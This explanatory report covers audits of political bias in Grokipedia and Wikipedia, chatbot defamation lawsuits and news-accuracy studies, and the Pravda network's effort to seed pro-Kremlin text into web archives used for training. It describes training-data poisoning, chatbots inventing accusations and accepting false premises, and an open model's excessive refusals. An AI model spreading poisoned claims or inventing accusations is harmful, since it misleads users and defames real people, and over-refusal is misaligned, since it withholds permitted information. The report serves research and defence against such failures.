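In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (July 2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie compared the two encyclopedias' entries on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four language models rated every entry from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favor). The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. When the researchers left out the definition for a sample of 100 pairs of entries, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same.

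All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia overall. On average, they rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's entries as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. On both sites, the bias more often favored the person.

The researchers then used expert ratings of political parties to test which views were associated with better treatment. On Grokipedia, each standard deviation further to the economic right raised a politician's rating by 0.221 points, with other views held equal. Support for LGBT equality lowered it by 0.095. On Wikipedia, the same support raised the rating by 0.077, and economic views made no significant difference. These effects are small, since neighboring ratings on the scale are one point apart. Politicians' ideology explained about 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

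In a study published in November 2026, Koch and Posztos examined entries on 1,614 US politicians. They used a classifier, a program trained to sort political text, to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An entry's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. Wikipedia states that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and that phrase was enough to raise the estimated probability of a conservative author from almost 0 to almost 1.

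In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' entries leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democrats' entries moved right about half the time, with an average change of almost zero. The researchers then looked at 1,022 politicians whose votes in Congress provide an ideology score, which runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In November, the difference between the encyclopedias was

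shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A Republican with a score of 0.5 would therefore move right by about 0.18, and a Democrat with a score of −0.5 would move left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30, so a moderate Democrat with a score of −0.2 would move slightly right.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favoring a party. Entries on Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 did not clearly shift more than entries on Republicans in similar races. But their equation also includes a general shift to the right, and on average only Republicans' entries read as if a political ally had written them.

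### Why the two audits disagree

Both audits found that Grokipedia treats right-wing politicians more favorably than Wikipedia does, but their findings on liberals differ. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia treats socially liberal politicians less favorably, while Koch and Posztos found that entries on the most liberal Democrats read as if a more liberal author had written them.

| | Vlahos and colleagues | Koch and Posztos |
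|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 1,394 members of governments worldwide | 1,614 US politicians, current and former |
| Measure of ideology | Experts' ratings of each party on nine scales | Individual votes in Congress, on one scale |
| Measure of tone | Whether a whole entry is biased for or against the person | Whether each sentence's author seems to support conservatives or liberals |
| Scored by | Four general-purpose models | One fixed classifier |

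Both could be right, because they measure different things. An entry might explain a liberal senator's policies in the senator's own terms and then criticize them at length. The classifier would count the explanation as a sign of a liberal author, while the judges would count the criticism as bias against the senator. Koch and Posztos have some evidence that this happens. In Democrats' entries, Grokipedia raised the average probability of a conservative author by 0.044 and that of a liberal author by 0.043, so the two changes nearly canceled out.

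The measures of ideology differ too. Party ratings can't separate a moderate Democrat from a very liberal one in the same year, so Vlahos and colleagues could not have detected stretching within the party. Koch and Posztos use a single scale, so they can't separate economic from social views. They also acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's positions. Applying both methods to the same US politicians, with human readers scoring a sample, would show which of these differences matters most.

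### Models as judges

The four judges in Vlahos and colleagues' audit had very different standards.

| Judge | Grokipedia entries rated neutral | Wikipedia entries rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four models gave an entry the same rating only 24 percent of the time. Auditors would have concluded that most politicians' entries are biased if they had used only Claude, but that few are if they had used only DeepSeek.

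A judge's political lean is harder to correct than its strictness. If a judge's rating is the entry's actual slant plus the judge's bias toward that kind of politician, a judge with a bias of +0.3 toward social liberals would rate a neutral entry on one of them at +0.3. Subtracting the Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating removes the 0.3, since both entries are about the same person. The comparison between the sites is therefore more reliable than the finding that Wikipedia favors social liberals, which relies on Wikipedia's ratings alone.

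Subtraction doesn't help if a judge is affected differently by the two sites' writing. A longer entry has more sentences that could lower its rating, and the Grokipedia entries in the sample averaged about 6,500 words, but the analysis did not adjust for length. The judges may also have learned what neutral prose sounds like partly from Wikipedia. Using four judges does little to correct for a preference they all share, and removing the definition of neutrality from the prompt doesn't change what they learned in training. Vlahos and colleagues say the ratings still need to be compared with those of human readers.

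Koch and Posztos's classifier is also a language model, so using a fixed version makes the results repeatable but not necessarily fair. Their most useful safeguard was a count of phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress, which involves no model. Grokipedia's entries on Republicans used those phrases more often than Wikipedia's did, but its entries on Democrats did not.

### The link to Wikipedia

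*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, is the best-known attempt to connect models' tone to Wikipedia's. Rozado searched an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia for paragraphs that mentioned any of 1,628 politically associated terms, mostly people's names. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the tone toward the person or organization in up to 200 paragraphs per term. Right-of-center figures had somewhat more negative scores in most groups, including US presidents, senators, governors and journalists, but there was no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

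Rozado then compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. One set came from a small model trained only on Wikipedia, and the other from OpenAI. In each set, Rozado measured how close political names were to positive and negative words. Names closer to positive words in the Wikipedia set tended to be closer to them in OpenAI's set as well. Rozado calls this correlation "mild-to-moderate" in the report, and a "slight similarity" in a summary for City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, which also describes the evidence as "preliminary".

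Rozado argues that Wikipedia probably influenced the models rather than the reverse, since OpenAI trained earlier models on it and models weren't writing Wikipedia's text in 2022. But Rozado concedes that something else could have influenced both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, because Wikipedia's editors summarize it and developers train models on it. If newspapers criticize a senator, the senator's name will probably appear near negative words in both sets of embeddings, even if OpenAI never used Wikipedia. OpenAI's embeddings also come from a separate model that it sells for tasks such as search, not from the one that writes ChatGPT's answers.

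Rozado could test for this by building a third set of embeddings from news stories alone. Let r_WO be the correlation between the Wikipedia and OpenAI sets, r_WN the one between Wikipedia and the news, and r_ON the one between OpenAI and the news. The correlation between Wikipedia and OpenAI that the news can't account for is

(r_WO − r_WN × r_ON) / √((1 − r_WN²)(1 − r_ON²))

If the three values were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the result would be 0.05 / 0.62, or about 0.08, and most of the apparent link would be gone. If r_ON were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the result would be about 0.28, and Rozado's explanation would look much stronger.

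In a review for The Signpost, also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Tilman Bayer (2024) took the report more seriously than some earlier accusations of bias and praised Rozado for using existing lists of names, which makes it harder to pick convenient examples. But Rozado did not check the automated scores against human readers, and most of the groups were American, although Wikipedia's editors and readers come from all over the world. The results for individuals don't always follow party lines. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average and Scott Morrison was roughly tied for the most positive, yet both led the same center-right Australian party.

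Bayer mainly objects to the assumption that an unbiased encyclopedia would write equally positively about both sides. If reliable sources criticize one party's politicians more, entries that follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy will too. Conservatives can reply that editors choose sources in a biased way, but a tone score can't show whether they do.

### Other explanations

Wikipedia is a small part of most training sets, and the rest also leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios ranging from 1.66:1 to 6.29:1.

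About 6 percent of the documents sampled from Olmo 3's main pretraining data had a political leaning. Wikipedia makes up about 0.04 percent of the model's training mix, so even if every Wikipedia entry were political, the site would supply less than 1 percent of the political text, assuming documents of similar length. Wikipedia therefore can't directly explain much of a general political lean in Olmo 3. But it could still greatly affect how the model portrays a politician whom few other websites mention.

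Ceron and colleagues also compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with the positions in their training data and found an average correlation of 0.88. But the pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never been trained on almost as well as its own. The researchers say the correlation doesn't establish cause.

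A developer's later training can also change how a model writes about people. Olmo 3's later training data contained less political material than the earlier data, but that material leaned further left. Rozado suspects that this stage amplifies an existing lean, since the chatbots leaned further than the base models. But base models often write incoherently, which would make any lean harder to detect. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already took the same side as the finished version on the eight issues, so its lean probably began earlier.

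Differences in tone can also reflect people's actual conduct. An accurate description of a governor convicted of fraud will be more negative than one of a governor with a clean record, and a model shouldn't even them out. The experiments that change only the name partly avoid this problem, because a politician's record shouldn't affect how a model reads a sentence about something else. But they can't show whether the model's negative association with a name began with the politician's conduct, a newspaper's politics or an editor's campaign.

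### Comparing models from before and after a campaign

Researchers could separate these causes by training one model on the entries from before the edits and another on the entries from after them, the same method that would test the changes to the entry "Hamas". They could pick many entries whose page histories show that a campaign changed their tone, and similar entries that no campaign touched, then ask both models to describe the people in both groups.

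Two snapshots from different dates would differ in more than the campaign's edits, since events continue during a campaign. A cleaner method is to train models on two copies of the later snapshot, one of which has the earlier wording restored only where the campaign changed it. The rest of the training data, including news coverage, would be identical, as would the people's actual conduct. Entries that no campaign touched would show how much the models' descriptions vary by chance.

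Suppose the campaign lowered the tone of its target entries by an average of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose also that the model trained on the campaign's wording describes the targets 0.06 more negatively than the other model does, and the comparison group 0.01 more negatively. The campaign's effect is then 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so about 17 percent of the change in the entries carried over to the model's descriptions. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times to rule out chance, and score the descriptions without knowing which model wrote them.

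They could then give both models the same chatbot training and ask again. If the effect grew from 0.05 to 0.10, the later training would be amplifying the slant from Wikipedia, while a fall to 0.01 would mean it was hiding most of that slant. Comparing these models with a third, trained without any Wikipedia entries on these people, would show how much Wikipedia contributes to their portrayal overall.

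The models would have to be large enough to learn about people who appear rarely in the data. To increase the chance of detecting an effect, researchers could start with a bigger difference than most campaigns produce, such as the difference between Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's entries on politicians. If models trained on each version described Republicans the same way, even though the entries differ by an average of 0.126 in lean, a subtler campaign about equally well-known people would be unlikely to change how a similar model portrays them.

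## Audits and court cases on false statements about people

When a chatbot says something false about a person, an edit campaign is only one possible cause. The model may have repeated a false claim from its sources, made one up, relied on old news, or mixed up two people. Audits and lawsuits rarely establish which of these happened.

### Four kinds of false statement

Suppose an auditor asks several chatbots about Varrold, the invented chemist.

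| Kind of error | What a chatbot might say | How a campaign could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited: a source contained the false claim | An inquiry found that Varrold fabricated data | By adding the claim to her entry |
| Outdated: the claim used to be true | Her university is investigating her | By deleting the result of the inquiry |
| Garbled: the model combined true statements wrongly | She lost her job over misconduct (another chemist in the same news story did) | Rarely, for example by deleting a sentence that distinguished the two chemists |
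| Invented: no source contained the claim | A former student sued her in 2019 | Only indirectly, by leaving gaps that the model fills with guesses |

The auditor can look for the same claim in old versions of Varrold's entry and in other pages that predate the answer. If an unusual detail matches, the error likely came from existing text, but a match on something vague, such as trouble with a university, could be a coincidence. If nothing matches, the auditor can check whether the claim is true of someone with a similar name or someone mentioned in the same articles as Varrold. A claim that fits nobody is probably invented, although its source may have disappeared from the web.

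Campaigns that only delete text are harder to trace, because there is no added sentence to match.

### News audits

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in February 2026 of six chatbots that could search the web. The researchers asked them 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1 percent correctly on average, ranging from 69.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. In a one-day test without answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

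English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall, even though only one of the six BBC services publishes in English. For questions in Hindi, it received only 3.1 percent of the citations, but that was more than any Hindi news outlet received. In training experiments, learning a fact in English barely helped a model answer in Arabic, but a chatbot with retrieval can fetch an English entry and answer from it in Hindi. A campaign in the English edition could therefore influence answers to people who don't read English. Suzgun and colleagues ran their queries from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

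Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7 percent it had found a different source with different details. Together, these retrieval problems accounted for 71.5 percent of the errors. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 percent, but a chatbot answered from English-language pages that gave 10 to 12 percent.

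In about 9 percent of the errors, the chatbot had credited a fact to the wrong person or organization, misread the right source, or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed". Confused dates and outdated information made up another 1.8 percent.

Suzgun and colleagues treated the BBC story as the truth, so they had no category for sources that were wrong. If a chatbot had copied a false sentence that an edit campaign had added to Wikipedia, they would probably have recorded only that it used a different source. Their figures are therefore evidence that chatbots depend heavily on which pages they find, but they don't measure how many errors chatbots copy from those pages.

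Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Ninety percent of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though assessing bias and choice of sources takes a lot of judgment.

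The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. A short biography can easily contain ten factual statements. If each had a 95.6 percent chance of being right, which was the best chatbot's score on the BBC questions, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.956¹⁰, or about 36 percent.

### Questions that contain the false claim

A campaign can also influence a chatbot through its users. Someone who has read the false sentence about Varrold may ask the chatbot why she fabricated data, instead of whether she did.

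Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots by changing one detail in each of 100 questions about real news. One question was how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported an estimate of 53 percent from the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that answered 53 percent would be crediting the Heritage Foundation with another organization's claim.

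| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. Grok 4 noticed fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude but gave more correct answers, because its search often found the right facts anyway. Search would be less likely to help someone like Varrold, about whom there is little to find. Newer models have since come out, and 100 English questions written by one model can't precisely measure how chatbots respond to ordinary users' mistakes.

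### Tests on private people

Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the Swiss open model, its developers tested whether it would defame private people. Xu and colleagues report that the testers asked about a nonexistent lawsuit and looked for answers that identified a real private person but got the person's biography wrong. The tests were in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

The models almost always rejected the claim about a nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian. They refused most requests for information about private people, and their other answers included disclaimers or were too vague to identify anyone. Xu and colleagues give no counts. The refusals may also reflect a general tendency to refuse, since the smaller model refused 81.5 percent of requests in a test of excessive caution and the larger one 67.6 percent, though some of those requests did warrant refusal. Refusing to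 discuss Varrold avoids defaming her but also withholds the fact that the inquiry cleared her.

The lawsuit test checks for errors that chatbots invent. To measure errors they learn from reference sites, auditors could collect 200 false sentences that stayed in entries about living people for at least a month before editors removed them. They could then write 200 equally plausible false sentences about the same people and ask chatbots, with search off, whether each sentence is true. If the chatbots confirmed 12 percent of the removed sentences and 5 percent of the new ones, the 7-point difference would be a rough estimate of the share they had learned from the entries. The auditors should keep the new sentences off the web so that crawlers don't collect them for training.

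### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. Its operators mostly publish on their own sites, but the material can spread when Wikipedia editors cite it, chatbots retrieve it or crawlers save it. In February 2025 the network spread a false story that Ukraine had secretly paid several Hollywood actors, including Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. Stiller denied it, and the "E! News" videos that supported the story were fake.

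In March 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, published a count of Wikipedia's links to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Many of the pages were biographies, especially of Russian and Ukrainian politicians and military personnel. Almost 80 percent of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in the English edition.

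The researchers did not establish who added the links. Some were in Ukrainian entries about Russian military losses, which a Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to want to publicize. The researchers also treat overlapping biographies in several languages as a sign of coordination, but volunteers often copy footnotes when they translate an entry. Even if the editors who added the links meant no harm, the links are still a problem because they send readers and search tools to unreliable sites.

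That same month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers to relevant questions. It warned of "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with text so that language models pick it up. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had included in its count some answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

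Alyukov and colleagues gave four chatbots 13 prompts, running each one four times in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report and accounted for 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 of the answers supporting a false claim had come from those five prompts, their rate would have been only 13 percent. The two studies didn't test exactly the same chatbots, but this is good evidence that 33 percent is not a typical rate.

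The network's sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four used them to support a false claim. About ten others presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". All 34 came from narrow prompts about details that better-known outlets hadn't covered, and none from the three prompts on widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the results to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, rather than to successful grooming.

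However, the two explanations are compatible. A campaign can succeed by publishing on subjects nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void deliberately. Almost any accusation against a little-known person fills a data void, so Alyukov and colleagues' results are much less reassuring about someone like Varrold than about famous disputes.

The study tested chatbots that could search, so it is weak evidence about what models learn in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English site, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy.

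DFRLab's other results justify less confidence. The training data for the large model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages, so DFRLab looked for older Russian material. When it gave the model the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023, the model completed the article almost word for word. But the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

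This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that repeating a text helps a model memorize it. It also suggests that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model learns, since developers filter pages and remove duplicates before training. A model that can finish an article may not repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 on known false narratives and report that it repeated few of them.

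### The lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits over chatbots' statements concern errors that seem to be invented or garbled.

| Case | Apparent kind of error | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Invented | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Invented, according to the company | A federal court returned it to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Invented, according to Starbuck | A Delaware judge let it proceed in July 2026 |
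| Keene v. Google | Possibly garbled | Keene filed an amended complaint in October 2026 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Garbled | A court sent it to arbitration in October 2024 |
| Two Munich publishers v. Google | Garbled, according to the court | Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal |

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and it described the American radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from the group. When Walters sued OpenAI, the court ruled that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken this as fact. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document. The journalist also had the real complaint and worked out within about ninety minutes that the answer was false. The court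 also found no evidence of fault by OpenAI, and Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, says Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of search results, falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The company says the cited pages didn't support the statement and that customers canceled contracts. It is claiming $110 million to $210 million in damages. Google has said that mistakes can happen and that it acted quickly once it learned of the problem.

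Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. He says the tools invented the accusations and the sources for them. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. Its motion to dismiss argued that he had not adequately alleged who received them, that Google acted with actual malice, or that they caused him damage. Judge Meghan Adams rejected the motion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She had to accept his factual allegations as true at this stage, so she has not decided whether they are.

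Some of Starbuck's evidence is text generated by the AI. He says this text included statements that the AI had shown false claims about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered a bias into it. Google replied that the user count is unreliable, since his whole case is that the AI gets facts wrong. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that the judge called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Google's objection is strong because models are often wrong even about what influenced their own answers.

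In the case most relevant to Wikipedia, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that a Google AI Overview in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Keene says Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". In court, Google has argued that AI Overviews are not statements of fact and come with a disclaimer.

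The television series *Black Bird* dramatizes how Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. That man was serving a life sentence, so the model may have attached his sentence to Keene. Anyone can check the entry's text from that week in its page history. Auditors should do this before blaming an edit campaign, because a chatbot can cite Wikipedia for a claim that never appeared there.

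Similar names can also lead AI systems to confuse one person with another. Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. In a Munich case, Google's AI Overview linked two publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), none of the pages the overview cited made that connection. The court held Google directly liable because the summary was Google's own content. Google plans to appeal, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026).

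### Fault for an inherited error

Suppose a chatbot tells Varrold's new employer that an inquiry found she had fabricated data, and she sues the developer. Unlike OpenAI in the Walters case, the developer could cite an encyclopedia entry, and perhaps four news reports, that made the same claim.

In the United States, the developer might first invoke Section 230, a law that protects website operators from liability for content that someone else provided. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that it doesn't cover falsehoods that an AI invents. The argument for protection would be stronger if the chatbot had quoted Varrold's entry and named it as the source. If the chatbot had reworded the claim and stated it as fact, a court could more easily treat the claim as the developer's own. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says it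 is unsettled how Section 230 applies to AI output.

Google made a related argument in Munich, saying that it had not adopted other people's content as its own (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). This was hard to argue because the connection at issue appeared in none of the sources. A faithful summary of a false entry would test the argument better, though the court also stressed that the AI rewrites and assesses what it finds.

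Varrold would also have to prove fault. If a court considered her a private figure, she would usually need to show that the developer was negligent. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the developer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Repeating someone else's accusation is not generally a defense to defamation, but a seemingly good source makes both kinds of fault harder to prove. Varrold could reply that careful developers don't state contested claims about living people as fact.

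Her case would be stronger if she had sent the developer the university's findings and the chatbot had kept repeating the claim. Starbuck and Keene say they warned Google repeatedly. Starbuck made a similar argument against Meta, which settled with him in August 2025. Courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a warning could increase the developer's fault only for answers given after it.

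The steps the developer could reasonably take after a warning would depend on where the claim came from. If the chatbot had retrieved an old copy of Varrold's entry, the developer could block that page. If the model had learned the claim in training, the developer might have to filter answers about her until it could retrain the model.

The editor who added the sentence may be more clearly at fault than the developer, since he cited a newspaper story that didn't support it. But Varrold would have to identify him. She might get the entry corrected instead of suing anyone, so the small number of lawsuits over inherited errors is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Invented errors are easier to sue over, because the developer often can't dispute that they are false and has no outside source to blame.

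## How a model should weigh a contested entry and state its uncertainty

When a chatbot finds the same accusation in an encyclopedia entry and four news reports, all five may rely on a single source. The chatbot's confidence should depend mainly on where the writers got the claim.

### Counting dependent reports

Suppose that before a chatbot reads anything about the inquiry into Varrold, the accusation has a 20 percent chance of being true. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that a report like the four from 2023 is three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the four reporters worked independently, each report triples the odds:

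0.25 × 3⁴ = 20.25, and 20.25 / 21.25 ≈ 95 percent

In fact all four took the claim from her entry, directly or through one another, so together they count as one report:

0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43 percent

A chatbot usually can't tell whether reporters copied, but it can get close to the right answer without knowing. Suppose a single report makes the accusation 60 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. If *c* is the chance that the reporters all copied one source, four matching reports multiply the odds by

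(0.6c + 0.6⁴(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.2⁴(1 − c))

With a 70 percent chance of copying, the accusation is about 45 percent likely to be true. Even with a 10 percent chance of copying, it is about 67 percent likely, far below the 95 percent for reports known to be independent. Four independent reporters would all make the same false accusation only 0.16 percent of the time, so if the accusation is false, copying is by far the most likely reason the reports agree.

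The entry may not justify tripling the odds either. Its original footnote cited a story reporting only that the inquiry had begun. A chatbot that opened the story would have little reason to change its estimate of 20 percent.

The university's notice matters more than any of this. If the university is 50 times as likely to publish a result clearing Varrold when she is innocent as when she is guilty, the probability that she is guilty falls from 43 percent to 1.5 percent. A chatbot that counted the four reports as independent would still be at 29 percent after reading the notice. Universities sometimes protect their staff, so 50 may be too high, but even a ratio of 5 would lower the probability from 43 percent to 13 percent.

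Sources can also depend on one another without copying. In The Cipher Brief, Dershowitz and Rindsberg object that the entry "Al Jazeera effect" relies on a scholar at Georgetown University's campus in Doha. Qatar funds both the broadcaster and the campus, and they call this circular sourcing "at an institutional scale". A shared funder is a reason to count two sources as less than fully independent, but it isn't evidence that the scholar's conclusion is wrong. Their article includes no reply from him.

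### Warning signs in the page history

An entry's page history, protection log and footnotes contain several signs that a developer could use.

| Sign | Use in retrieval | Use in training | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the sentence | Compare the current version with older ones | Keep a contentious claim only if it appears in several snapshots | A false sentence can last for years in an entry few people read |
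| Revert history | Check whether editors keep removing and restoring this sentence, and read their reasons | Label or leave out passages in dispute on the snapshot date | People also fight over true sentences |
| Leading editor's share of the text | Look for sources that this editor didn't choose | Label the entry or sample it less often | The editor may just be a diligent enthusiast |
| Page protection | Read the version from before the dispute as well as the locked one | Copy the page again after the lock ends | A lock can preserve either side's wording |
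| Whether the cited source supports the claim | Open the source and compare | Drop unsupported claims about living people | The source may be offline, or may have copied the entry |

The last check is the most valuable because it tests the claim itself. The other signs are about the people who edited the entry and mostly help a developer decide which claims to check first.

How strongly a sentence's age suggests that it is true depends on how many people have read it. Suppose one reader in 10,000 would notice a false sentence and fix it. In an entry with ten views a day, the false sentence has an 86 percent chance of surviving 150 days. With 1,000 views a day, the chance is well under one in a million, unless somebody keeps putting the sentence back. Long survival is therefore decent evidence for an uncontested sentence about a president, but almost none for one about Varrold.

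Dershowitz and Rindsberg would add behavioral signs, such as a narrow focus on one subject, skill with Wikipedia's procedures and edits that consistently favor one side. A retired engineer who writes only about bridges and knows the procedures would match the first two. Consistent slant is more informative, but somebody has to read the edits to find it.

### Automated checks

Thomas Adler and Luca de Alfaro at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began publishing work on a text-reputation system, later called WikiTrust, in 2007. Editors gained reputation when later editors kept their contributions and lost it when others quickly undid them. Each piece of text started with trust based on its author's reputation and gained more when other reputable editors revised the page but left it alone. The system showed doubtful passages on an orange background.

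In tests on past versions of Wikipedia, human judges were more likely to rate edits by low-reputation authors as poor, and other editors were more likely to undo those edits later. This helps against vandalism, but the system also gives more trust to text that survives, and a campaign aims to make its text survive. Every editor who fixed a comma in Varrold's entry without opening the footnote would have made the false sentence look more trustworthy. The developers also designed a version to resist groups of fake accounts, but an established editor with a grudge has a genuine reputation and doesn't need fake accounts.

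In 2019, Wikimedia Foundation researchers and their colleagues published a program that predicts which sentences need a citation. The Foundation later built models that estimate reference need and reference risk. These tools can help volunteers find badly sourced entries, but they don't check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

SIDE, a system that Fabio Petroni and colleagues described in 2023, flags citations that seem not to support their claims and searches the web for better ones. For the 10 percent of citations it ranked most doubtful, human raters preferred its replacement to the original 70 percent of the time. SIDE would probably flag the newspaper story in Varrold's footnote, but it might then recommend the February profile, which states the accusation outright. A checker therefore also has to establish whether the supporting page is older than the sentence on Wikipedia,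 and where the page's author got the claim.

Even a model with all this information may not use it. When Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually matched how the models had behaved when the sources conflicted. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown in practice. Developers should therefore test how a chatbot handles a contested entry rather than rely on its answers about Wikipedia's credibility.

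### Remedies in training

Developers could compare several snapshots instead of trusting one. Suppose a campaign keeps a false sentence up 60 percent of the time, and a developer takes five snapshots on random dates. Keeping every sentence that appears in at least three of them would eliminate brief vandalism, but it would raise the campaign's chance of success from 60 to 68 percent. Requiring the sentence to appear in all five would cut that chance to 8 percent.

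That strict rule would also help campaigns that delete true statements. If someone keeps a true sentence out of an entry 40 percent of the time, that sentence has only an 8 percent chance of appearing in all five snapshots. The rule makes the most sense for contentious claims about people who aren't public figures, where Wikipedia's policy favors leaving out what editors can't support. For other claims, labeling the dispute is probably better than deleting the text.

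Several groups have tested labels. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for most of a model's pretraining. Their model with 1.6 billion weights did as well on standard tests as one trained normally on about 50 percent more text. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt also made the model's output less toxic. So models can learn to associate a label with a style and quality of text, but a label for the whole site doesn't distinguish Varrold's entry from any other.

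Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on useful statements marked with one random string and misleading statements marked with another. In later training, the models learned more from new statements marked with the first string. A developer could in principle attach one marker to passages in dispute and another to passages whose sources check out. But the experiment used synthetic data, and nobody was trying to get false statements marked as useful.

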